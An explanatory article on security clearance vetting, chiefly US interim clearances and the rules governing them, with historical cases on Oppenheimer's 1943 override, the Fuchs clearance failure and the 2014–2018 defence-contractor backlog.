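# Interim security clearances and political overrides of vetting decisions

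## What a security clearance is, and how access can come before or against the decision

A security clearance is a government's formal decision that a person is eligible to see classified information, meaning information that officials believe would damage national security if disclosed. Officials first vet the person by checking their finances, relatives, foreign contacts, arrests, and alcohol and drug use. Vetting for the most sensitive posts can take more than a year, and the employer usually wants the person to start well before then.

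Governments deal with the wait for full vetting by granting access on preliminary checks while the inquiry continues. Leaders also sometimes grant access after vetting officials have advised against it. Both practices have a long history. In 1943 General Leslie Groves ordered a clearance for Robert Oppenheimer at Los Alamos despite the doubts of army security officers. In 2026 the British government was still answering questions about the vetting of Peter Mandelson, its former ambassador in Washington. AI developers have recently faced a similar choice, with people wanting to use models before testers have finished checking them.

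Most of the well-documented cases are American, so the US system is the one to learn first. (In Britain a Cabinet Office body, United Kingdom Security Vetting, carries out the checks and recommends or decides the outcome.)

### From sponsor to need-to-know

A federal agency must sponsor a person for a US security clearance, as individuals cannot apply for themselves, and the same agency makes the final decision (Congressional Research Service, 2023). The access the agency requests depends on the job. The levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, and two further categories have tighter rules. Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) covers intelligence sources and methods, and special access programs cover particular highly sensitive projects. Senior White House staff often need Top Secret clearance with access to SCI (TS/SCI).

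The applicant first fills out the SF-86, a long questionnaire about homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts and travel, debts, drug use and trouble with the law. Security staff check it for gaps. At the Department of Energy, which clears its own employees and contractors under an order called *Personnel Security* (2022), they must check that the answers cover the full periods asked about and that the applicant has explained any answers that need it.

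Next, investigators gather facts about the person from records, interviews and finances. The depth of this background investigation depends on the clearance level. The U.S. Air Force manual *DoDM 5200.02_AFMAN 16-1405* (2018) matches Secret to a "Tier 3" investigation and Top Secret and SCI to a "Tier 5". Tier 3 investigators work mostly from records, while Tier 5 investigators also interview the applicant and people who know them. The investigation is by far the slowest stage. In the last quarter of 2017, a time of heavy backlog, a Top Secret clearance took 501 days on average, according to The Soufan Center's *Security Clearances in 2018* (2018), compared with the government's goal of 114 days.

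Investigators send their report to an adjudicator, the official who decides whether the person may have access. This decision is called adjudication. At the Department of Energy, only trained federal employees designated in writing may make it. If the file holds nothing of concern, they must grant the clearance. Otherwise they must resolve the concern, and they may send the applicant written questions, hold a recorded interview, pull a credit report or ask for a psychiatric evaluation. They then document each significant issue in the person's security file, along with the facts for and against. Because an ordinary case leaves this written record, the lack of one in an unusual case is significant.

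A clearance alone does not give someone access to any particular file. *Executive Order 12968*, issued by President Bill Clinton in 1995 and still in force on this point, requires an eligibility decision, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need-to-know. A need-to-know exists when whoever holds the information judges that the recipient requires that specific material for an official task. The holder must check this need and challenge requests that look unfounded. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence repeated the same conditions for contractors in a June 2026 memorandum, *Security Executive Agent Policy on Submittal of Applications*.

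A few officials do not go through this process. The 1995 order's definition of "employee" excludes the president and vice president. Members of Congress and federal judges get access through their office, without a background investigation, though they must still have a need to know. For everyone else, the order rules out eligibility based on title, rank or affiliation, so a president's relative who joins the White House staff also needs a clearance.

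### The whole-person judgement

Under the 1995 order, an adjudicator may grant eligibility only where access is "clearly consistent with the national security interests of the United States", and must resolve any doubt in favour of national security. Adjudicators don't apply this demanding standard to each blemish separately, because that would exclude a great many people.

Adjudicators apply Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), which the Director of National Intelligence issued and which took effect in June 2017. *Adjudicative Guidelines (SEAD 4)*, a guide from the law firm Compass Rose Legal Group, lists the directive's thirteen kinds of concern. Four relate to loyalty: allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference and outside activities. Six relate to conduct and health: sexual behaviour, personal conduct (including lying on the form), alcohol, drugs,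 psychological conditions and crime. The other three are money, the handling of protected information and the use of information technology. Every executive agency that adjudicates must use this list, and the Department of Energy, in *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter*, rewrote its own criteria to match.

When a concern arises, the adjudicator weighs the "whole person" before deciding: how serious the conduct was, how long ago it happened, how old the person was, whether they acted freely, what has changed since, whether it is likely to happen again, and whether someone could use it to pressure them. A fact or condition that reduces the risk enough to allow access is called mitigation. Much of this has nothing to do with guilt. As The Soufan Center notes, investigators examine holdings, debts and foreign travel to look for vulnerability to blackmail or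 improper foreign influence, and an applicant with a brother in a hostile country's army may have done nothing wrong.

Thomas Egan worked as a laborer at the Navy's refit base for Trident submarines in Bremerton, Washington, a job that required a clearance. The Navy raised his criminal record and his past drinking. According to the Federal Circuit's opinion in *Thomas E. Egan, Petitioner, v. Department of the Navy, Respondent* (1986), Egan replied that he had paid his debt to society, that alcohol had not been a problem for more than three years, and that his supervisors vouched for him. Time passed, changed habits and good references are about the most common forms of mitigation. In May 1983 the director of the Navy's civilian personnel command found that the reply did not "sufficiently explain, mitigate, or refute" the concerns, and refused him a clearance. Another official could have read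 the same file and cleared him. The order describes eligibility as a discretionary decision, and officials can disagree about it even when they agree on the facts.

### What preliminary checks can and cannot find

An interim clearance, which US rules also call temporary eligibility, is access that security officials grant before the background investigation or adjudication is complete. The Code of Federal Regulations lists the minimum for a Top Secret interim when no agency has a current investigation of the person: a completed SF-86, a favourable review of it, an expedited request for the full investigation, and a check of FBI records and government indexes of earlier investigations. Fingerprints are used to match the applicant to any criminal history. An older Navy rule, *Temporary Access (Interim Clearance)*, added a review of any records the local command held and described the decision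 as a risk assessment made in expectation of a favourable result.

These preliminary checks find only what somebody has already recorded. They can turn up an arrest, but not a private loan from a foreign businessman that the applicant leaves off the form, or domestic violence that nobody reported to the police. Those come out when an investigator interviews a former spouse or obtains bank records. The Defense Security Service, which then handled contractors' clearances, acknowledged in *Interim Clearances for Industrial Personnel Clearance Applicants* that at the interim stage the adjudicator has to rely on the information provided. The preliminary checks are therefore weakest against applicants who conceal things, and catching those applicants is a large part of the purpose of vetting.

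They can also err the other way. An honest applicant with a complicated answer about debt may be refused an interim clearance and have to wait. *What You Should Know About Interim Security Clearances*, published by Military.com, notes that applicants cannot appeal that refusal, which makes it a poor guide to the final decision. Outsiders cannot easily learn how agencies make interim decisions. ClearanceJobs' *I Have Some Issues Is an Interim Clearance a Pipe Dream* (2024) says there is much public guidance on final decisions but little on interim ones, partly because interim decisions are subjective judgments about risk management.

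A person with an interim clearance can see much the same material as a fully cleared colleague. Brookings' *Security clearances at the White House*, a commentary from the 2018 dispute over President Trump's staff, notes that someone with an interim clearance at the TS/SCI level sees TS/SCI intelligence. However, interim clearances do not generally cover communications-security material (codes and their keys), NATO secrets or restricted nuclear data. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center also lists interim status among the reasons an agency may decline to accept a clearance that another agency granted.

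When officials withdraw access, they can cancel a badge and a login, but, as Brookings put it, "You can't make people forget what they've already learned." Someone who is refused a full clearance after a week on an interim one has already had a week to read classified material. After a year, the amount exposed could be very large, and it would have been exposed to someone the full investigation found to be a risk.

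The main argument for interim clearances is that they avoid a long delay. An agency that waited 501 days for a final decision would have left a new engineer idle throughout, and US defence contractors routinely rely on interim clearances for that reason.

### Executive Order 12968 and SEAD 8

The legal basis for interim clearances is section 3.3 of Executive Order 12968, which is narrower than everyday practice might suggest. Officials may grant temporary eligibility before the vetting process ends only "in exceptional circumstances where official functions must be performed." They must include a justification with the grant, and the agency must speed up the initial investigation.

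The holder may also see only particular, identified categories of information needed for the functions that justified the early access. A temporary grant of everything at a given level is hard to reconcile with that wording unless someone has determined that the job requires all of it. Only security personnel whom the agency head has authorised to make eligibility decisions may grant temporary access, so the new recruit's manager cannot.

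The order requires the agency to notify the holder in writing that further access depends on a favourable outcome. If approval is not granted, access ends immediately, together with any assignment that requires it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary eligibility for access* (1998) also allows the agency to revoke temporary eligibility at any time based on unfavourable information from the investigation.

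As written in 1995, section 3.3 of the same order sets no maximum number of days for temporary access by people whose investigations are unfinished, a gap that matters a good deal for later cases. People who have already passed an investigation and temporarily need a higher level fall under section 2.3, which limits their access to 180 days and to specific information listed in a written access record. For people still under investigation, the 1998 regulation kept eligibility valid until the investigation and adjudication were complete. A slow investigation therefore produced a long interim clearance, and the least-examined people could hold temporary access the longest. Intelligence Community Directive 704 (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2008) closed the gap for SCI by restricting temporary access to emergencies, hostilities or exceptional circumstances and capping it at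 one year.

The later instrument is SEAD 8, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Temporary Eligibility* (2020), which took effect on 18 May 2020. It brought under one policy temporary access to classified information, temporary access at a higher level, one-time access, and temporary eligibility for a sensitive or more sensitive position. It also rescinded the investigative standards for temporary access that an earlier board had issued in 1997. SEAD 8 requires a grant to be "in the national security interest", which sounds easier to meet than the "exceptional circumstances" test in Executive Order 12968, but the directive relies on that order as one of its authorities and cannot loosen it, so the two have to be read together.

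The Department of Energy's security offices, for example, may grant temporary eligibility for "urgent operational or contractual exigencies or exceptional circumstances". The 1995 order used the phrase about contractual exigencies only for people already cleared at a lower level. The department's general clause combines these exigencies with exceptional circumstances, so a contractor's deadline begins to look like a sufficient reason for temporary eligibility. The offices must enter temporary access in the national databases, except for one-time access, which they record locally.

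### Who may overrule an adjudicator

The rules provide several ways to overturn an adjudicator's refusal. A refused applicant may appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. The agency head may personally decide the appeal, based on the panel's recommendation, and that decision is final. The Secretary of Energy keeps the authority to grant or deny any clearance in the department. For SCI, the Director of National Intelligence keeps the same authority "in any case" under *ICD 704*.

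SEAD 4 also allows formal exceptions for people who do not meet its standards, and ClearanceJobs' *New Security Clearance Criteria Released SEAD 4* (2017) describes several kinds. With a waiver, the official grants access despite a serious unresolved concern because the benefit clearly outweighs it. A condition adds security measures when the applicant has only partly mitigated a concern. A deviation allows access despite a significant gap in the investigation. The official must record the exception so that the next agency to review the person can see that they did not meet the usual standards. Congress also allows the Director of National Intelligence to waive investigative requirements, under the U.S. Code's *Security Executive Agent* section.

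The president is above all of them. In 1994 Congress instructed the president to set procedures for access by order or regulation. That provision, now in the U.S. Code, allows the president to permit exceptions to the rule that access follows a background investigation. Executive Order 12968 resulted from that instruction, and a president can amend it or direct an exception to it.

The case lawyers cite most on this subject is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Egan lost his clearance and therefore his job, and he appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal civil servants' challenges to dismissal. The Federal Circuit held that the Board could examine the Navy's reasons for refusing the clearance, but the Supreme Court reversed, by five votes to three. Justice Harry Blackmun called the question "narrow" and answered that the Board had no statutory authority to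 review the substance of a clearance decision when it reviewed the dismissal that followed. He wrote that the usual presumption in favour of review "runs aground when it encounters concerns of national security", in a passage reproduced in the Fed Circuit Blog's *Department of the Navy v. Egan*.

Blackmun's reasoning went further than that answer. He traced the power to control access to national security information to the president's role as commander in chief, and said that it exists apart from any grant by Congress. He also described a clearance decision as a prediction about a person's future behaviour that outsiders are badly placed to second-guess. These passages are the source of the common claim that a president may clear anyone.

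The holding is narrower than that. The Navy had refused Egan access; nobody had granted it over an adjudicator's objection, and no president had taken part. Fisher (2009), in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a study for the Law Library of Congress, objects that officials and scholars cite the decision for "broad and even unchecked constitutional powers" when it began as a dispute about what Congress had meant in a statute. Blackmun himself allowed for exceptions with the words "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". Goldberg, in the Yale Law Journal, cites commentary interpreting the case as leaving Congress free to provide for review of the substance of clearance decisions. Justice Byron White, dissenting with Justices Brennan and Marshall, thought Congress had already done so, because the civil service statutes gave Egan a hearing by a procedure that also protected secrets.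 The Court also left unclear what happens when someone refused a clearance alleges discrimination or another constitutional violation, which the Federation of American Scientists, in *Security Clearance Denials and Constitutional Rights*, called "a recurring source of confusion".

None of this gives much reason to doubt that a president may grant access against advice. Fisher's objection is to the claim that the power is unlimited, and the 1994 statute supports the same view as Blackmun's broader passages. Courts have said so little partly because it is hard to think who could sue when a president grants a clearance unwisely, whereas a person who is refused one has a grievance.

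Under section 6.4 of the 1995 order, employees below the president who knowingly and wilfully grant eligibility or allow access in violation of the order face sanctions up to removal from their jobs. The president is not an "employee" under the order. Letting someone read a document could therefore be lawful if the president instructed it, but a violation if an aide allowed it on their own initiative.

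Whether a grant was wise is a separate question from whether it was lawful, and public arguments about clearances constantly confuse the two. Saying that the president has the authority answers a complaint that he broke the law, but not a complaint that he trusted the wrong person. The outcome doesn't settle whether the grant was wise either, if Blackmun was right that a clearance is a prediction, because a reckless grant may do no harm and a careful one may end in a leak. The remaining test is whether the official knew what the adjudicator knew, wrote down why the benefit outweighed the concern, and limited the access accordingly. SEAD 4 already requires roughly this of an official who signs a waiver, and it seems a fair test for a president or prime minister too, even where no rule binds them to it.

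### Interim access, override and bypass

People get access before or against a vetting decision by three routes, which differ in who decided and what they knew.

Officials grant interim access after preliminary checks, while the investigation or adjudication continues. For example, an engineer might start reading missile drawings on an interim Secret clearance while investigators are still calling her former landlords.

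An override occurs when someone with authority over the outcome grants access that the vetting officials advised against or refused. For example, an adjudicator might deny a physicist a clearance because of his debts, and the head of the agency might read the file and grant the clearance anyway.

A bypass occurs when someone receives classified information without a clearance decision, or after a refusal that nobody reversed. For example, a speechwriter's boss might forward her the classified morning summary even though she never filled in an SF-86.

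Cases can move from one category to another. If an adjudicator refuses someone who already has an interim clearance, section 3.3 requires access to stop that day. If a superior with the authority to do so reverses the refusal, the continued access is an override. If everyone just leaves the login active, it is a bypass, though the person using it may notice no change. Some cases fit two categories from the start. Orpett (2025) reported in *Presidential Action on Security Clearance for White House Employees* that in January 2025 President Trump ordered interim TS/SCI clearances of up to six months for staff on a list from the White House Counsel. The access was interim in form, but the president made the decision to grant it, not the security personnel to whom section 3.3 assigns that decision.

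## Los Alamos, 1943: Oppenheimer cleared on General Groves's order, Fuchs on a British assurance

Two physicists with communist pasts had access to the secrets of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, that produced the bomb. Army security officers did not want to clear him, but General Groves, who ran the project, overrode them in writing. Klaus Fuchs came with a team of British scientists, and the Americans let him in because Britain told them it had cleared him. Fuchs passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union.

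### Groves's order of 20 July 1943

General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the army, made Oppenheimer scientific director before security officers had cleared him. On 25 February, Groves and James Conant, a science adviser to President Roosevelt, addressed him by that title and set out his duties in *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer* (Groves and Conant, 1943). The security officers still had not cleared him by July.

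The security officers objected to Oppenheimer's past associations. According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* (1954), he admitted that he had been a "fellow traveler", someone who supports Communist causes without necessarily joining the party, from late 1936 until around 1942. Groves knew this. He recalled in his memoirs, in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *He had had almost no administrative experience of any kind*, that he had read all the original evidence himself instead of relying on the officers' conclusions. He later testified that a security officer would not have understood the significance of many things in the project.

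On 15 July, Groves verbally instructed the District Engineer, the officer who administered the project, to clear Oppenheimer. He confirmed the instruction in writing five days later, ordering clearance "without delay, irrespective of the information which you have concerning Mr. Oppenheimer". He gave one reason: "He is absolutely essential to the project."

The order is two sentences long. It shows who took the decision and why, which is more than was recorded for many later overrides, but it does not describe or weigh the officers' concerns. Groves's statement that Oppenheimer's potential value outweighed any security risk comes from his memoirs, written after the bomb had worked. He also wrote that he signed the order partly "to remove the matter from further discussion". The security organisation was not yet fully under his control, so he may have wanted to end an argument he might otherwise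 have lost.

By July, refusing Oppenheimer clearance would have been hard. Groves testified that Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had told him to save even a single day if he could, and that anyone on the project who foresaw a day's delay was to bypass the chain of command and telephone Groves directly. Replacing the head of the laboratory after five months would have delayed the project by far more than a day. If the officers had finished vetting Oppenheimer before February, Groves could have weighed him against other candidates.

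Groves could hardly limit what Oppenheimer saw as director of the laboratory, but he did restrict his travel. On 29 July, in *Oppenheimer's Travel Guidance*, Groves (1943) asked him not to fly, not to drive himself more than a few miles, and to take a guard when driving about town, particularly after dark. Groves presented these requests as protection, but a guard would also have known where Oppenheimer went.

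The security officers kept pursuing the matter. On 26 August Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash and Lieutenant Lyall Johnson questioned Oppenheimer in Berkeley. Lawyers were still settling the exact wording of the army's transcript in 1954, according to a guide to that year's hearing, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*. Oppenheimer told the officers that somebody had approached three people on the project for information, but he would not name the go-between. Colonel John Lansdale, another security officer, questioned him in September. Oppenheimer named Haakon Chevalier, a friend who taught at Berkeley, only when Groves said he would order him to give the name. Even then he did not correct the claim about three people, which he later said he had made up.

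All of this happened after Groves signed the July order, so it could not have affected that decision. He kept Oppenheimer on even though he now knew that Oppenheimer had shielded a man involved in an attempt to obtain secrets, which was arguably a harder decision than clearing him in July.

### What MI5 knew about Fuchs

Fuchs had joined the German Communist Party and fled to Britain in 1933. Britain interned him as an enemy national early in the war and sent him to Canada, then released him. In 1941 Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist at Birmingham University, recruited him to Tube Alloys, the British atomic bomb project. Fuchs soon offered its secrets to the Soviet Union, in late 1941 according to MI5's own account, *Klaus Fuchs*, or in 1942 according to the National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy*.

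MI5 had reason to ask about Fuchs before that. Reynolds (2003), in *How atom spy slipped security net*, reviewed newly released MI5 files and found that the German consul in Bristol had told the local chief constable in 1934 that Fuchs was a communist. The tip was correct, but the British understandably discounted it because it came from the Gestapo and the Nazis accused many of their opponents of communism. Prime Minister Clement Attlee said after Fuchs's trial that officials had looked into the tip and found no support for it, but Reynolds found no sign in the files that anyone had examined it.

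In 1941 MI5 asked the chief constable of Birmingham whether Fuchs had come to notice for his politics. The chief constable replied that Fuchs had not, that Peierls vouched for him, and that Fuchs said he took only a "passive" interest. When MI5 looked again in 1943, its officer Daphne Bosanquet had an informant's report that Fuchs joined in routine propaganda but was not prominent in it. After a two-week check of his mail, she concluded that he had caused no trouble in his job for some years and that "we can safely let him continue in it."

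These enquiries were suited to finding a political agitator but poor at detecting a spy, who has every reason to keep quiet. Another officer, A. d'Arcy Hughes, wrote at the time that such a man was unlikely to cause trouble but "might well be expected to be passing information to undesirable quarters." His colleagues went ahead anyway. When Fuchs was about to leave for the United States, Major Garrett of MI5 wrote that he would be "rather safer in America", where he would find it hard to meet communists. In 1944 Garrett advised against mentioning Fuchs's "proclivities" to the American authorities.

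### What the Americans checked

The Americans did not investigate Fuchs. The FBI's case file states that the Manhattan District, the army organisation that ran the project, never asked for an investigation of Fuchs or anyone else in the British mission. Groves relied on the British Supply Mission's assurance that British security had cleared every member before the trip.

In April 1943 the FBI agreed with army intelligence to investigate people connected with the bomb only when the army asked. The Manhattan District gave the Bureau Fuchs's name in March 1944, and only because the Bureau had enquired about the British personnel. That August the District reported that Fuchs was moving from New York to Los Alamos. Neither message led to an investigation.

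The FBI compiled this history after Fuchs's arrest and had an obvious interest in blaming someone else, but the Atomic Energy Commission's records support it. The Commission, a civilian body, took over the programme from the army in January 1947, under an act that required FBI investigations of people who would see restricted data. When Fuchs wanted to visit that autumn, a British office in Washington wrote to the Commission on 22 October and received his clearance on 7 November. The FBI found no record that the Commission had sent his name for a check. In February 1950, days after the arrest, the Commission's general manager, Carroll Wilson, confirmed that its policy was still to accept British and Canadian clearances, "just as they accept ours".

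An American investigator might have found grounds for suspicion. By September 1949 the FBI could tell the British that Fuchs's name appeared in a captured German list of communists and Soviet agents, and that he had a married sister in the United States whose husband had belonged to the Communist Party in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The German list may not have been available in 1943, but a routine question about relatives in America would have turned up the sister.

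Fuchs met his American courier, Harry Gold, in New York and Santa Fe and gave him technical information on the bomb's design. According to MI5, this information, together with material from other sources, helped the Soviet Union develop what was in effect a copy of the American weapon. Gibbs estimates in the Cambridge thesis *British and American counter-intelligence and the atom spies, 1941-1950* that the atom spies together brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least a year. Nobody can separate Fuchs's share exactly, but Oppenheimer testified that Fuchs's leak was "by far the most grave" of those known (reprinted in Polenberg, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, 2002).

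Fuchs returned to Britain in 1946 and joined the atomic research establishment at Harwell. MI5 investigated him again and watched him for several months from January 1947. It found nothing because he had temporarily stopped meeting his Soviet contacts, as Kassimeris and Price (2023) explain in *'What did you do to them Klaus?'*. Codebreakers exposed him by reading Soviet messages about a source in the Manhattan Project. He confessed in January 1950, and in March a court sentenced him to fourteen years, the maximum.

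The British government responded with positive vetting, a much more intrusive check on people in atomic work. The atomic talks between Britain, the United States and Canada stopped when police arrested Fuchs. *What's the Context?* (2020), by British government historians, argues that the case did not change the fundamentals of atomic cooperation, while other historians describe a crisis between Britain and the United States.

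### Oppenheimer's clearance in 1954 and 2022

In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance. General Kenneth Nichols, who had administered the Manhattan District under Groves, signed the letter of charges. A personnel security board heard the case behind closed doors for four weeks in April and May 1954 and voted two to one against Oppenheimer. The Commission revoked his clearance on 29 June.

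The army knew most of the personal history in the case by 1943. Its officers had known about Oppenheimer's left-wing associations before Groves cleared him, and they had recorded the Chevalier story themselves. But Oppenheimer now admitted that part of what he told Pash was "a cock-and-bull story", and the charges also covered his later opposition to a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. His accusers also compared his testimony with the old transcripts. He said he would not have supported the return of a former student, Rossi Lomanitz, to the project in October 1943 had he known that Lomanitz was a Communist, but the transcripts showed him telling Lansdale in September 1943 that he did know.

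Between 1943 and 1954, the standard for clearing Oppenheimer changed more than the facts about him did. *Oppenheimer Replies* (Oppenheimer, 1954), his reply to the charges, quotes the question before the Commission, which was whether employing him would endanger the common defence and security and whether it was "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security". American adjudicators still use nearly the same wording. Oppenheimer had also become easier to do without, since he was running the laboratory in 1943 but was a consultant by 1954, and the Commission could simply stop using him.

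Groves testified on 15 April as a witness for Oppenheimer. Roger Robb, the board's lawyer, asked whether he would clear Oppenheimer now. Groves based his answer on the Atomic Energy Act, which required the Commission to determine that a person's access "will not endanger the common defense or security". He read this to mean that any reasonable presumption of danger, even a 5 or 10 per cent chance, ruled a person out regardless of past performance or usefulness. "I don't care how important the man is," he said. On that reading he would not clear Oppenheimer.

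Groves had cleared Oppenheimer in 1943 because the project needed him. He was now interpreting a 1946 statute that, as he understood it, did not allow clearance for that reason. His two answers are therefore consistent, and he did not say that he had been wrong in 1943. His reading of the act is still open to doubt, since it would exclude many people whose past associations created only a small chance of harm.

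The security officers ended up on different sides. Lansdale, who had questioned Oppenheimer in 1943, testified at the request of Oppenheimer's lawyers. Pash appeared two weeks later, on the same day as William Borden, whose letter to the FBI accusing Oppenheimer of being a Soviet agent had helped start the case.

On 16 December 2022 Jennifer Granholm, the Secretary of Energy, ordered that the Atomic Energy Commission's 1954 decision against Oppenheimer "be vacated", according to the Department of Energy's *J. Robert Oppenheimer Personnel Hearings Transcripts*. In the Department's *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022), she said that the Commission had used a flawed process that broke its own regulations, and she also mentioned bias in the proceedings. A finding that the Commission broke its rules is a good reason to cancel its decision,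 but it does not establish whether a fair board applying the 1954 standard would have cleared Oppenheimer, or whether Groves was right to clear him in 1943.

### An open override and an unexamined assurance

People usually count Groves's order as a success and the acceptance of Fuchs as a disaster. Governments may do better when a senior official openly accepts a known risk than when they take somebody else's word, but these two cases support that conclusion less than they appear to.

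The contrast holds only on the American side. British officials cleared Fuchs, a valuable physicist, even though they knew of allegations that he was a communist and an MI5 officer had objected. Coldspur's *The Mysterious Affair at Peierls (Part 2)*, a polemical essay by an independent historian, says that the ministry employing Fuchs in 1941 admitted having no qualms about recruiting a communist. That looks much like what Groves did with Oppenheimer. If so, both countries knowingly took a risk, which turned out well with Oppenheimer and badly with Fuchs.

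Groves might not have refused Fuchs even if MI5 had sent him the file. He had just cleared Oppenheimer, who had years of communist associations, and he was in a hurry. He might have put Fuchs under surveillance, but MI5 watched Fuchs's mail in 1943 and watched him again in 1947 without catching him. Ordinary American vetting was no guarantee either, since some of the Soviet Union's atomic spies were American.

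Judgments of these two clearances depend heavily on hindsight. Nobody has shown that Oppenheimer passed secrets, but if he had, Groves's order to clear him "irrespective of the information which you have" would be notorious. Bosanquet's note would look like a sensible decision not to persecute a refugee if Fuchs had been loyal.

Nobody knows how many similar decisions there were. Kassimeris and Price write that during the war Britain cleared a significant number of scientists with communist beliefs who would have failed vetting in peacetime. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist with such beliefs, spied for the Soviet Union and went to prison in 1946. Most of the others caused no scandal for historians to study, and some of the failures stayed hidden. In *The Viennese Connection*, Brown identified Engelbert Broda as another wartime nuclear spy only after Britain released its files decades later.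 Comparing known-risk clearances with clearances on trust would require the outcomes for everybody in both groups, and no such count exists.

Regardless of how either man turned out, the two clearances differed in who knew about the security concerns. Groves knew the concern about Oppenheimer, so when the Chevalier story emerged he could connect it with what he had already read and demand a name. The officers who knew about the concern with Fuchs were in London and had decided not to pass it on, so nobody at Los Alamos had a reason to question him.

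## Interim clearances for US defence contractors

Every year, the US Defense Department grants interim clearances to tens of thousands of employees of private companies, such as engineers, programmers and mechanics, so that they can start work before their full background investigations are finished. The officials who grant these clearances have usually found nothing against the person, but they have made only limited checks.

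In 2018, contractors' employees held 921,065 of the roughly 4.08 million US clearances, according to Senator Dianne Feinstein in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Open Hearing* (2018). Much of the public information about their interim clearances comes from that hearing and the Defense Department's later written answers.

### From application to interim clearance

A company's facility security officer, who handles security matters with the government, submits the application, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) decides. DCSA replaced the Defense Security Service in 2019. Executive Order 12968 reserves early access for "exceptional circumstances", but DCSA's *Interim Clearances* says the agency routinely considers every applicant from a cleared contractor for an interim clearance. The company therefore does not have to argue that it urgently needs the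 applicant.

An interim clearance requires the usual preliminary checks and proof of US citizenship. The adjudicator applies the same standard as for a final clearance, but with much less information about the applicant.

According to an older official page, *Interim Clearances for Industrial Personnel Clearance Applicants*, the agency usually granted an interim clearance within five days, and the holder could then see most of the classified information the job required. ClearanceJobs' *What is an interim security clearance* puts the wait at five to ten days after the agency receives a properly completed form.

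The Defense Department used to label applicants who did not get an interim clearance "declined" in its records. It later changed the label to "Eligibility Pending", which is fairer because the investigation continues and may well end in a clearance.

People can lose an interim clearance for ignoring an official request for information, as well as for what the investigation finds. If they don't respond in time, usually within 15 days, DCSA can change their status to "No Determination Made", and the company must then cut off their access until the agency restores their eligibility.

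### The backlog of 2014–2018

An interim clearance is only as temporary as the investigation behind it, and by 2017 investigations had become very slow. Brenda Farrell of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, told the Senate committee on 7 March 2018 that the number of pending investigations had risen from about 190,000 in August 2014 to more than 710,000 in February 2018. (The committee's chairman, Richard Burr, gave a lower figure of 547,000 at the same hearing.)

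The government had caused much of the backlog itself. Charles Phalen, the head of the investigations bureau, told the Associated Press that the government stopped using one of its investigation contractors after a data breach there in 2014, and so lost 60 per cent of its capacity to investigate. *Security clearance backlog has led government agencies to issue risky interim passes* (Riechmann, 2017) reported that the bureau had since hired hundreds of investigators, but that Phalen still called the backlog "way high".

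Waiting times grew accordingly. Federal Times reported GAO findings that the share of agencies meeting their timeliness targets for Top Secret clearances with SCI access fell from 59 per cent in 2012 to 10 per cent in 2016. The Federation of American Scientists' *Clearance Backlog* cites a White House figure of 380 days for a Top Secret clearance in the last quarter of 2017, about 100 days more than a year earlier. That figure covers only the fastest 90 per cent of cases, which is presumably why it is lower than The Soufan Center's average for the same quarter.

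In January 2018 GAO added the clearance system to its High-Risk List of government programmes that it thinks need broad reform. Farrell told the senators that the investigations bureau had no plan to reduce the backlog. Senator Martin Heinrich then asked whether the government tracked interim clearances by type and agency. She replied that individual agencies might have that information, but that it did not exist at the level GAO had examined, so GAO had listed the system without knowing how many people were working before their checks were finished.

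The Defense Department gave the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence figures for its own contractors in written answers, published in *Security Clearance Reform* (2018). The department granted 63,480 interim clearances to contractors' staff in fiscal year 2016, 79,490 in 2017, and another 46,874 by March 2018, about halfway through the next fiscal year. Interim Top Secret clearances rose fastest, from 12,505 in 2016 to 19,112 in 2017. Skipping the full investigation loses the most information at this level, because the full investigation for Top Secret includes interviews.

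### Dan Payne's warning

On 6 September 2017 Dan Payne, then director of the Defense Security Service, told an intelligence conference, "I got murderers who have access to classified information." He also mentioned rapists, paedophiles and people involved in child pornography, and said he was pulling their interim clearances "on a weekly basis". The fullest quotation of his remarks is in *Cummings Investigates Alarming Report of Violent Criminals Being Given Security Clearances* (2017), a press release issued a month later by the House Oversight Committee Democrats. Representative Elijah Cummings had written to Payne, the White House and the Director of National Intelligence, asking among other things for details of any holders of interim clearances who had criminal convictions.

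Riechmann noted that Payne did not say how many such people his agency had found, whether their crimes were recent, or whether any had mishandled classified material. The Government Executive commentary *No, the Government Doesn't Have a Problem With Murderers Getting Security Clearances* (2017) called Payne's remark misleading.

In the same speech, however, he said, "If we don't do interim clearances, nothing gets done." Government Executive's *Leadership Vacancies Have Slowed Security Clearance Reform, Officials Say* (2017) reports him saying that the CIA did not allow interims for new applicants, but that the Defense Department's workload made them "a necessity". He wanted investigations to go faster so that fewer people spent a long time on an interim.

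Six months later, at the Senate hearing, Kamala Harris read Payne's words back to him. He said his agency had issued about 80,000 interims to contractors' staff in the previous year. About 58,000 people then held one, and had done so for between six months and two years. In the same year the government had refused a final clearance to 486 contractors' staff, of whom 165 had held interims. The agency had withdrawn 151 of those interims because of what the investigation found. The other 14 people had done something wrong after they received their interims.

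Withdrawing 151 interim clearances in a year works out to about three a week, so Payne's phrase "on a weekly basis" in 2017 was accurate for withdrawals in general. He did not break the 151 down by offence, so they could include one murderer or several, and many of the people may have had nothing worse than undeclared debts.

Of the 486 people who failed, 321 had never held an interim clearance. The agency routinely considered all contractor applicants for one, so it had presumably looked at most of these people early and declined to grant it. If so, the preliminary checks stopped about two thirds of those who eventually failed and let a third through, which is a better result than Payne's speech suggests.

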